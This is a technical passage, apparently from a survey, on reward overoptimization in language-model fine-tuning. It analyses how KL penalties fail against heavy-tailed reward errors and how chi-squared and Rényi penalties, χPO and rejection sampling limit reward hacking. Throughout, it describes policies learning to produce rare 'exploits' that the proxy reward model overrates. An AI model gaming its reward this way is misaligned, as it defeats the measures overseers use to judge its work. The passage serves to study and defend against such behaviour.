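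The early rise in proportion to √KL is what we would expect from the bound if rewards have roughly normal tails. Mroueh explains the later fall by assuming that the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, which is close to assuming the fall itself. The resulting bound on the true reward, a √KL term minus a term linear in KL, has the same shape as the best-of-n curve.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and best-of-n with the theoretical maximum reward at each KL, on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to the maximum throughout, while PPO and even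 the newer GRPO achieved only a fraction of the possible gain. These maxima are for the reward being optimized, and in the running example a policy far below the maximum was much the better one.

### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold score but couldn't describe the relationship by a clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If developers have M comparisons and allow a KL of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

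√(min(log M, K))

Their model treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assumes that a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The limit from K is the σ√(2K) bound. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about responses outside the comparisons. The best of m independent normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m), so the gain can't exceed about σ√(2 log(2pM)), however large K is. They also construct a data set and a proxy that come within a factor of √2 of the combined limit when both budgets are large.

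For the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The data sets ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000, with 300 for each of 1,000 prompts in the largest. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. They repeated this with the tilted policy in place of best-of-n. The square root of log M accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noiseless, and about 95 to 96% when simulated annotator noise flipped a third of the labels.

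The evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is strong, since gains proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because with the smallest proxy log M alone fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better with noisy labels. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget K grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only 2.3 more nats. Because p is a stylized quantity that developers can't measure directly, the rule is for adjusting a budget that already works. The theory also doesn't cover the danger of exceeding the budget. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing this harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Surplus KL is therefore wasted but harmless in the theory, whereas optimizing a real proxy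 past the peak lowers the gold reward.

The experimental results are more favorable than developers would get in practice, because the researchers located each peak using gold scores, which developers don't have, and tested no policies trained by reinforcement learning. The model also contains nothing like an exploit. In the running example, 5.4 nats is enough for a policy to produce exploits 65% of the time, and a KL budget based on the number of comparisons could easily exceed that.

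### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Developers could also limit KL by stopping training at a set threshold. Gao and colleagues tested whether a penalty adds anything to this by running PPO at several penalty strengths, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy score, but the gold score was the same at every penalty strength. They called the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping" and set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold.

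A KL penalty leads to the highest proxy reward available at a given KL, but not necessarily the highest true reward, because a policy can raise its proxy reward by exploiting the proxy. At G's KL of 0.044, the tilted policy has a proxy reward of 0.240 and a true reward of 0.056, while G has a proxy reward of 0.201 and a true reward of 0.199.

Gao and colleagues saw signs that their result was sensitive to training settings. They also note that PPO already limits each update, which slows the drift from the reference even when the explicit penalty is zero. Their experiments therefore compared PPO's built-in limit with and without an added KL penalty, and the result may not carry over to algorithms that lack such a limit.

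If β is large enough, a penalty does have a practical advantage, since training settles at a finite distance and nobody has to choose when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods at seven values of β, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. These methods build the KL penalty into the loss, but the results still followed the same rise and fall, and the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Most of the runs with weak penalties peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse, so they would have benefited from early stopping too.

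Some developers now use no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues cite large reasoning-model runs that succeeded without one, and some of the work they cite argues that a large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer. They warn that dropping it with a learned reward model or a language model as judge risks letting the policy exploit errors in the reward. They instead penalize the size of the training gradient, on the theory that exploitable errors tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward. This outperformed a KL penalty with all three kinds of reward, without holding the policy near its starting point.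 But the theory doesn't cover broad, flat errors, and the proof assumes continuous actions, while text is discrete.

Strengthening the penalty also has limits. *ARMOR* (2026) studied training in the phase where overoptimization begins and found that a larger β sharply reduced the KL divergence but reduced forward KL much more slowly. A model could still concentrate on a few shortcut responses with only a small penalty, provided the reference already produced them. At β = 1, an extreme setting in those experiments, the penalty held back all changes to the policy, including useful ones.

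## How a KL limit fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed

The square-root bound on how much the average reward can rise under a KL limit holds only if the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy tails there is no bound. If the proxy reward has a finite mean and a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, then for any target M and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above M.

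### Building the policy

The proof constructs such a policy using a high threshold t and a number c. It raises the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same, and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by a common factor. Let q be the reference's probability of scoring above t, and let rewards be shifted so that their average under the reference is zero.

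The change moves probability c/t − q from outputs that average below zero to outputs that all score above t. Therefore

rise in average proxy reward ≥ (c/t − q) × t = c − tq

Because the mean is finite, tq shrinks to zero as t grows, which leaves a rise of at least about c. The policy has only two density ratios, so its divergence is

KL = (c/t) × log((c/t)/q) + (1 − c/t) × log((1 − c/t)/(1 − q))

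For large t, c/t lies between q and 1. The second term is then negative, and the first is at most c × log(1/q)/t. A reward is heavy-tailed exactly when log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks to zero as t grows, and the KL divergence does too. Choosing c above M completes the proof.

Suppose the reference policy's outputs score above t with probability t^(−3), for t of at least 1. Their average score is then 1.5, and those that score above t average 1.5t. The table shows what happens when a policy raises the probability of scoring above t to 10/t.

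| Threshold t | Chance above t, reference | Chance above t, new policy | Density ratio above t | Rise in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10^6 | 1 in 10 | 10^5 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 1,000 | 10^9 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 10^13 | 15.0 | 0.00029 |

In the last row, the new policy makes some outputs ten trillion times as likely. KL multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, about 30, by the new policy's probability of producing those outputs, 1 in 100,000. The resulting KL is only about 0.0003, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. Larger gains in proxy reward require little more KL. With c = 10,000 and t = one billion, the proxy reward rises by 15,000 at a KL of 0.0005.

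The same recipe fails on lighter tails, with exponential tails as the borderline. If the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), then log(1/q) equals t, and the KL approaches 10 nats instead of zero. For a normal distribution, the KL grows without limit.

The result applies to language models because the new policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on that response's score, so the KL between the two policies equals the KL between their score distributions. A model that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over responses, given the right next-token probabilities.

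A KL penalty fails in the same way as a KL limit. The average of e^(reward/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every penalty coefficient β, so the tilted policy doesn't exist and the penalized reward has no maximum.

With milder heavy tails, the average score can still grow without limit while the KL stays bounded, but it grows more slowly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a Weibull distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x^θ) for some θ below 1. In policy terms, the example amounts to using best-of-n a fraction 1/log n of the time and sampling normally from the reference otherwise. The KL stays below 1 nat for every n. With θ = ½, the average score rises by about 15 when n is a million and by about 29 when n is a trillion.

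### What happens to the true reward

If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the reference's. For example, if the true reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the square-root bound limits the change in its average to 0.024 at the KL in the table's last row, while the proxy reward rises by 15. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The name overstates the damage here, because the optimized policy is still about as good as the reference.

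The true reward can fall substantially if it has a heavy *lower* tail. If every output above the threshold has a true reward as low as its proxy score is high, the true reward in the same row falls by about 15. A KL limit essentially does not restrict the average of any heavy-tailed quantity, whether it is the proxy, the error or the true reward.

### When light tails are enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without bound if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

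The tilted policy multiplies each output's probability by e^(true reward/β) × e^(error/β). When the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true reward, which is the same as if training had used the true reward itself. This argument requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do. With exponential tails, the penalized reward has no maximum once β is small enough.

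To check whether the problem is specific to KL, they also analyzed an optimizer that samples from the reference policy and accepts only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold, again assuming that the error and the true reward are independent. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true reward is unbounded, raising the threshold makes the average true reward of accepted outputs grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises.

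Under the power law from the table, an error above 990 is only 3% more likely than an error above 1,000. If we keep only outputs whose measured reward exceeds 1,000, an output with a true reward of 10 is therefore only 3% more likely to pass than one with a true reward of 0. Almost everything that passes has an ordinary true reward and a very large error. This selection barely raises the true reward, even though it moves the policy far from the reference, with a KL of about 21 nats.

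*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar division for best-of-n when true rewards are bounded and errors are independent of them. As n grows, the true reward approaches its maximum if errors are normal, levels off somewhere above the reference's average if their tails are exponential, and eventually returns to that average if their tails are heavy. The decline can come very late. In simulations with up to 512 draws, the true reward rose throughout for one heavy-tailed error distribution, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. A true reward that is still rising is therefore weak evidence that the errors have a light tail.

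### Errors that depend on the true reward

The theorem about heavy tails holds even if the errors depend on the true reward, but the reassuring results for light tails require independence, which is doubtful in practice. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward, though they acknowledge that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

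Weaker assumptions that seem sufficient are not. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward, and all the tails are light. But extreme scores come almost entirely from the middle range, so the true reward of selected outputs can't grow past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within that range a higher true reward still makes it easier to pass the threshold.)

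Best-of-n selection can even do worse than picking an output at random. Gui and colleagues show that if normally distributed errors are most spread out at one level of true reward, best-of-n converges to that level, which may be below average. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked 83% of output pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the case where answers are simply right or wrong and each group's scores are normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and later fails. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

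n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

This is about 3,000 draws when the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations differ by 0.5. They then used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This is direct evidence against independence, and it means light tails alone don't make a proxy safe to optimize.

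### Would training find these policies?

The theorem proves that certain policies exist but doesn't show that training leads to them. In the table's last row, the reference produces an output above the threshold once in 10^18 responses. Training that starts from the reference would be very unlikely to find this policy, because reinforcement learning reinforces outputs that it samples. The first row is more realistic, since a large run could sample an output that occurs once in a million responses, but there the KL is about 1 nat, which is no longer negligible. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL would both grow, although PPO did learn to produce extreme outputs when they added an artificially heavy-tailed error to the reward.

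They also offer a toy model of what a fixed KL limit might encourage. In it, training can adjust the quality of ordinary responses, the frequency of exploits and how extreme the exploits are. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, making them less frequent loses much more reward than lowering the quality of ordinary responses. Training would therefore sacrifice quality first to stay within the limit.

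The policy in the last row behaves like the reference in 99,999 of 100,000 responses, so a sample of its outputs probably wouldn't reveal the difference. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post presenting the theorem, objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs, and that their rewards would stand out as outliers. The author conceded the point for current methods and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post. He still worried that future methods might generalize to exploits they had never tried, or reinforce behavior internally where people can't see the rewards.

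### Finite outputs and large rewards

If the set of possible responses is finite, the reward has a maximum, so gains can't be infinite, but they can still be large. The first row of the table would barely change if no output could score above 10,000.

The running example shows the same thing with only three groups of responses. Policy E raises the proxy reward by 0.098 at a KL of 0.036. If the reward model scored exploits at 10,000 instead of 10, E would raise the proxy reward by 99 at the same KL, because KL does not depend on scores. How much proxy reward a policy can gain at a given KL therefore depends on how high the scores of rare outputs go and how rare those outputs are.

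### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 2 7B-chat had written. The scores looked roughly normal except for Starling's on random tokens, where an outlier left the result ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama text because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

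Sampling can't reach very rare outputs, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores, using a method developed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of

0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35 nats

and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. For the same KL, a policy could keep only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which would gain almost five standard deviations if the scores were normal. They concluded that the reward models are probably light-tailed.

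The evidence is good for ordinary text but weaker for rare outputs. In the running example, a sample of 16,000 outputs from the reference has a 20% chance of containing no exploits. The search maximized the score without regard to probability, so it could have missed a more likely sequence with a slightly lower score, which a policy could favor with far less KL divergence. A light-tailed proxy also doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in the error and the true reward could cancel, though this would be unusual.

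Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) took 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers to a math problem and found that the upper tail of a Skywork reward model's scores closely matched a normal distribution's. *BEACON* (2025) found that a Nemotron reward model's scores were roughly normal overall but were skewed or had outliers on some questions. Zhang and colleagues describe open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy under a KL penalty to find token sequences that fooled a Skywork model, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's. This suggests that ordinary text is a poor guide to what an optimizer can find, but it doesn't establish a heavy tail under the reference, because the scores come from the trained policy.

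Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, used scores from toxicity classifiers instead of reward models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs appeared to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference almost vanished. The classifier's probabilities, which can't exceed 1, looked heavy-tailed, but their log-odds looked light-tailed. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable.

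Studies also use the word "tail" in different ways. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for rewards between 0 and 1 by taking the reciprocal of each reward's distance from 1. A large index describes how scores crowd toward the maximum, and doesn't mean that the rewards are heavy-tailed in the sense of the theorem.

A more direct test is to check whether the highest-scoring responses are good. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average, and all six were on the same code-generation task. Such failures were rare, but 32 responses per prompt are too few to show what happens among the top 1 in 1,000.

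### Rewards from real outcomes

Heavy tails are more plausible when the reward is a real outcome, such as profit, than when it is a reward model's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) models occasionally huge rewards with heavy-tailed distributions. In its illustration, some of the 10,000 samples from a power-law distribution are near 400, while 10,000 samples from a normal distribution span a range of less than 10.

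Rewards based on speed could also have heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the factor by which it speeds up a program, and a faulty timer sometimes reports times close to zero, with all small values about equally likely. The chance of a reported speed-up above t then falls only in proportion to 1/t, a much heavier tail than the one in the table.

A reward can be heavy-tailed without its error being heavy-tailed. A trading agent's largest profits may be real, in which case its developers want it to pursue them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes theoretical work in which optimization stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. The faulty timer is the dangerous case because all its extreme values are errors.

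### Squashing the reward

Developers can avoid the theorem's conditions by clipping each output's reward to a fixed range, as researchers have done with Atari games. In the running example, clipping at 1 gives exploits and good answers the same proxy reward, so training keeps them in their original ratio of 1 to 999, and the true reward approaches 0.989 as the penalty weakens.

Clipping the reward at 1 works because 1 is the highest reward any response deserves, but developers may not know that number. With a clip at 5, exploits fall from 65% of responses to 1.3% at β = 1, but they make up 57% at β = 0.5. A squashing function that preserves the order of the scores doesn't help best-of-n, because best-of-n uses only that order.

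Squashing the *average* reward instead of each output's reward makes the problem worse. Once the benefit of a higher proxy reward levels off, the best way to improve the penalized objective is to reduce the KL. With heavy tails, a policy can do this while keeping its proxy reward high, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that every near-optimal policy would have a true reward close to the reference's.

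If the extreme values are real, clipping creates a new error. When a trading agent's profits are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward. Taking logarithms preserves the difference but gives less protection. For the faulty timer, the logarithm of the speed-up has an exponential tail, so the KL-penalized reward has a maximum only if β is greater than 1.

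## Chi-squared and Rényi divergences, which charge more for rare outputs

A KL limit fails against heavy tails because it charges only for the logarithm of the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

chi-squared(trained || reference) = average density ratio under the trained policy − 1
= average of (density ratio − 1)² under the reference

The two lines are equal because the density ratio averages 1 under the reference policy. Some papers halve the divergence, so a penalty strength of 0.1 in those papers is 0.05 here.

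For the two policies in the running example, with the terms in the order ordinary answers, good answers, exploits:

G: 0.8001 × 0.889 + 0.1998 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 − 1 = 0.11
E: 0.8911 × 0.990 + 0.0989 × 0.990 + 0.0100 × 100 − 1 = 0.98

E is slightly closer to the reference than G under KL but about nine times as far away under chi-squared, so a chi-squared limit can permit G and forbid E.

### How far the average error can shift

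Let w be the density ratio, and let the reward error have mean m and standard deviation s under the reference. Since w − 1 averages zero under the reference, subtracting m from the error changes nothing, and

rise in average error = average of (w − 1) × (error − m) under the reference

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is the square root of chi-squared, and that of error − m is s, so

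rise in average error ≤ s × √chi-squared

For E the bound is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, which is exactly how much its average error rises. Equality holds whenever w − 1 is proportional to error − m, and E meets this condition because it raises the probability of the exploits and scales everything else down by the same factor. For G the bound is 0.067 and the actual rise is zero.

The square-root bound for KL allowed a rise of 1.25 at E because it uses a σ of 4.7, whereas the chi-squared bound uses the ordinary standard deviation of 0.2.

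This can be enough to guarantee an improvement. Suppose developers set a chi-squared limit just wide enough to allow G. The average error can then rise by at most 0.067, so any policy within the limit that raises the proxy reward by more than that must also raise the true reward. G raises the proxy reward by 0.100, so its true reward must rise. Under a KL limit just wide enough to allow G, a policy could produce exploits 1.2% of the time and raise the average error by 0.23. That is more than G's proxy gain, so the gain would not guarantee a higher true reward.

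### A linear optimum instead of an exponential one

With a penalty of β × chi-squared, the training objective is the average, under the reference, of

reward × w − β(w − 1)²

subject to w averaging 1. Raising w slightly for one output gains reward − 2β(w − 1) per unit of reference probability. At the optimum this marginal gain must be equal for all outputs that keep some probability, since otherwise moving probability between them would help. Solving for w gives

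density ratio = max(0, (reward − t) / 2β)

where the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio grows linearly with the reward, and outputs that score below t disappear altogether. Under KL the ratio grows exponentially and nothing ever reaches zero.

| β | Share of good answers | Share of exploits | Chi-squared | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
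| Reference policy | 10% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.06% | 0.025 | 0.151 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.26% | 0.62 | 0.350 | 0.299 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.50% | 2.5 | 0.600 | 0.499 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1.0% | 9.8 | 1.090 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 4.6% | 29 | 1.414 | 0.494 |
| 0.005 | 91% | 9.1% | 90 | 1.818 | 0.000 |
| 0.001 | 55% | 45% | 2,032 | 5.055 | −3.956 |

With the chi-squared penalty, true reward peaks at about 0.89, near β = 0.05. With the same faulty proxy, the highest true reward under any KL penalty was 0.113, because KL multiplies the odds of an exploit over a good answer by e^(9/β), so exploits take over before good answers have gained much. With chi-squared, an exploit's density ratio is at most ten times a good answer's until t rises above zero, and by then ordinary answers have already dropped to zero probability.

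The decline after the peak is also gentler. Training leaves the model worse than the reference only when β drops below about 0.0056, a ninth of its best value. With KL, this happened once β fell below about two-thirds of its best value. Developers who can't measure the true reward therefore have much more room for error in choosing β.

Until clipping starts, the gain in true reward is exactly the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the reference, divided by 2β. Under KL, the corresponding formula was only an approximation for large β. The true reward rises only if the covariance is positive. If the proxy scored exploits at 10,000 instead of 10, the covariance would be about −10, and even the gentlest training would lower the true reward.

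The Cauchy–Schwarz bound also gives a guarantee for the penalized policy. Whatever the value of chi-squared, s√chi-squared − β × chi-squared is never more than s²/(4β). Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − β × chi-squared − s²/(4β)

At β = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.989 − 0.490 − 0.200, or about 0.30, and the actual gain is 0.79. So this guarantee is informative if s is known, but a modest sample will usually underestimate s.

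### When the rare output is the good one

If the exploits were instead breakthroughs, equally rare but truly worth the 10 points that the proxy gives them, none of the distances would change. E would then be about as good as G, since each would raise the true reward by about 0.1, but E would still have nine times G's chi-squared divergence.

At β = 0.05, the chi-squared optimum produces a breakthrough 1% of the time and has a true reward of 1.09. The KL optimum at β = 1, which performed very badly before, produces breakthroughs 65% of the time and has a true reward of 6.61. To reach 65% with a chi-squared penalty, developers would have to lower β to about 0.0007, which would leave them unprotected if the rare outputs turned out to be exploits.

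A policy that always gives a breakthrough has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999 (in general, 1/q − 1 for an output with reference probability q). Chi-squared suits tasks where the reference already produces good answers fairly often and training only has to make them more common, but it is a poor fit when the aim is to discover something the reference almost never does.

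### Rényi divergences

A chi-squared limit rules out the power-law policy that got around the KL limit. That policy's KL divergence was only 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10^8. Raising the threshold lowers the policy's KL divergence but raises its chi-squared divergence. The scores in that example have a variance of 0.75, so no policy within a chi-squared limit of 1 can raise the average score by more than 0.87.

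Chi-squared also fails when the tail is heavier. Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability t^(−1.5), so its score has a finite mean but infinite variance. If a new policy scores above one million with probability 1 in 100,000, its average score rises by about 30, but its chi-squared divergence from the reference is only 0.1. At higher thresholds, the same gain requires even less divergence.

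Rényi divergences extend the idea. For an order α above 1,

Rényi divergence of order α = log(average of w^α under the reference) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it equals log(1 + chi-squared), so a limit on either one can be converted exactly into a limit on the other. The Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio.

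| Order | G | E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.257 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 4.09 |

E becomes the more distant policy at an order of about 1.1, so even a slight move away from KL reverses the ranking.

Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, shows that a limit of order α controls any error for which the average of |error|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. The exponent falls from 2 at order 2 to 1.33 at order 4 and 1.11 at order 10. For the t^(−1.5) tail, any order above 3 is enough. No order helps with the faulty timer from the previous section, because its errors don't have a finite mean.

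Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that maximizes the reward under a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, the density ratio is proportional to

(reward − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero below it

Order 2 gives the linear rule again. At order 3 the ratio grows with the square root of the reward, and at very high orders it is nearly the same for everything above the threshold. In the running example with t = 0, the true reward is 0.89 at order 2, 0.97 at order 3 and 0.99 at order 10. Higher orders achieve these gains by giving almost no weight to an exploit's extra points, but they would give just as little weight to the extra points of a breakthrough.

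The same paper bounds the possible rise in reward when the chance of a reward more than x from its average is at most about e^(−x^θ), up to scale. With a Rényi limit of ε, the rise is at most a(ε + b)^(1/θ) + c, where a, b and c are constants. This rules out the unlimited gains that KL permits for θ below 1, but it doesn't cover power-law tails. The constants are also large. For θ = ½ and order 2, they allow a rise of more than 300 times the reward's scale even when the policy hasn't moved. The bound s√chi-squared is far tighter for small ε, but chi-squared grows exponentially with ε, so the new bound is better when ε is very large.

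### A one-line change to direct preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a chi-squared penalty into DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's implied reward, β log(density ratio), with

β × (density ratio + log(density ratio))

and clips the difference between the two responses' values to a fixed range. The first term comes from chi-squared (in its halved form) and the second from KL. The KL term is there for a technical reason. A pure chi-squared penalty can drive an output's probability to zero, and a zero doesn't reveal how bad the output's reward was, so the reward can't be recovered from the policy. Any positive amount of KL prevents this, and the theoretical guarantee is the same for every weight between zero and one.

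If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy's density ratios are at most about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty, but can reach about e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 10 and β = 1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

The main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy the developers might have wanted. Let C be the average density ratio under that comparison policy, which is 1 plus its (unhalved) chi-squared divergence. A low C means that the reference often produces what the comparison policy produces, so the data cover it well. χPO needs a number of preference comparisons proportional to C/ε² to come within ε of the comparison policy's true reward. DPO's requirement depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if nobody wants that policy.

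The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz bound again to show that a reward model that is accurate on the reference's responses can be wrong on the trained policy's responses by an amount proportional to √(1 + chi-squared). A penalty proportional to chi-squared outgrows this error, so the optimizer can't gain much by moving to where the reward model is unreliable. A KL penalty may not grow fast enough to limit that gain.

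The theorem has demanding conditions. The model must be able to represent the optimal policy, preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and developers must choose β using C, which they don't know. If they choose β without it, the amount of data needed grows with C² instead of C. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which may be cyclic. The bound on the shortfall contains a factor of e^(2R), which is 485 million for R = 10, and Huang and colleagues regard this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem is therefore useful for seeing how the amount of data needed scales, but not for working out how many comparisons to collect.

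A four-action example shows the difference from KL. The data contain n comparisons, and the reference policy chooses A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D otherwise. A has a reward of ½ and D has a reward of 0. Either B or C has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, but there is a fair chance that neither appears in the data. In that case, the reward model has no basis for ranking one above the other and may rank the wrong one higher.

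Suppose it does, with n = 100. Always choosing A would earn 0.50, and the reference earns 0.255. With the best β for each penalty, the KL policy earns 0.42 and the chi-squared policy earns 0.49. Halving β drops the KL policy to 0.249, slightly below the reference, because it now chooses the overrated action about half the time. Halving β for chi-squared lowers the reward by only 0.005. Tuning β helps KL here but can't make it match chi-squared, and Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which their lower bound holds for every β.

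They also tested χPO on summarization, using a model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO collapses when β is small, but χPO doesn't. At the standard setting in the first row, however, the gap between them is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO also adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, so the same β gives it a stronger penalty, and its policies did stay closer to the reference in KL. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than its shape. The results, which Huang and colleagues call preliminary, are good evidence that χPO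 is robust to badly chosen settings, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

### Choosing among sampled responses

Developers can also apply a chi-squared penalty without training the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) do this by rejection sampling in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Their algorithm draws a batch of responses from the reference, scores them, and finds the threshold t that makes the density ratios average 1 over the batch. It then considers the responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its density ratio, and returns the first one accepted. If none is accepted, it returns one more draw from the reference.

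The method needs roughly R/β draws, whereas sampling from the KL optimum in the same way can take about e^(R/β). The cap on density ratios that protects against reward errors also reduces the number of draws needed.

Ordinary best-of-n already has some of this protection. Its density ratio never exceeds n, and by a bound of Zhang and colleagues its chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is a little under n/2. But a larger n makes the batch more likely to contain a good response and also more likely to contain an overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that in bad cases the shortfall from a well-covered comparison policy grows in proportion to √n. With chi-squared sampling, β controls how cautious the sampling is and n only determines the amount of computation, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

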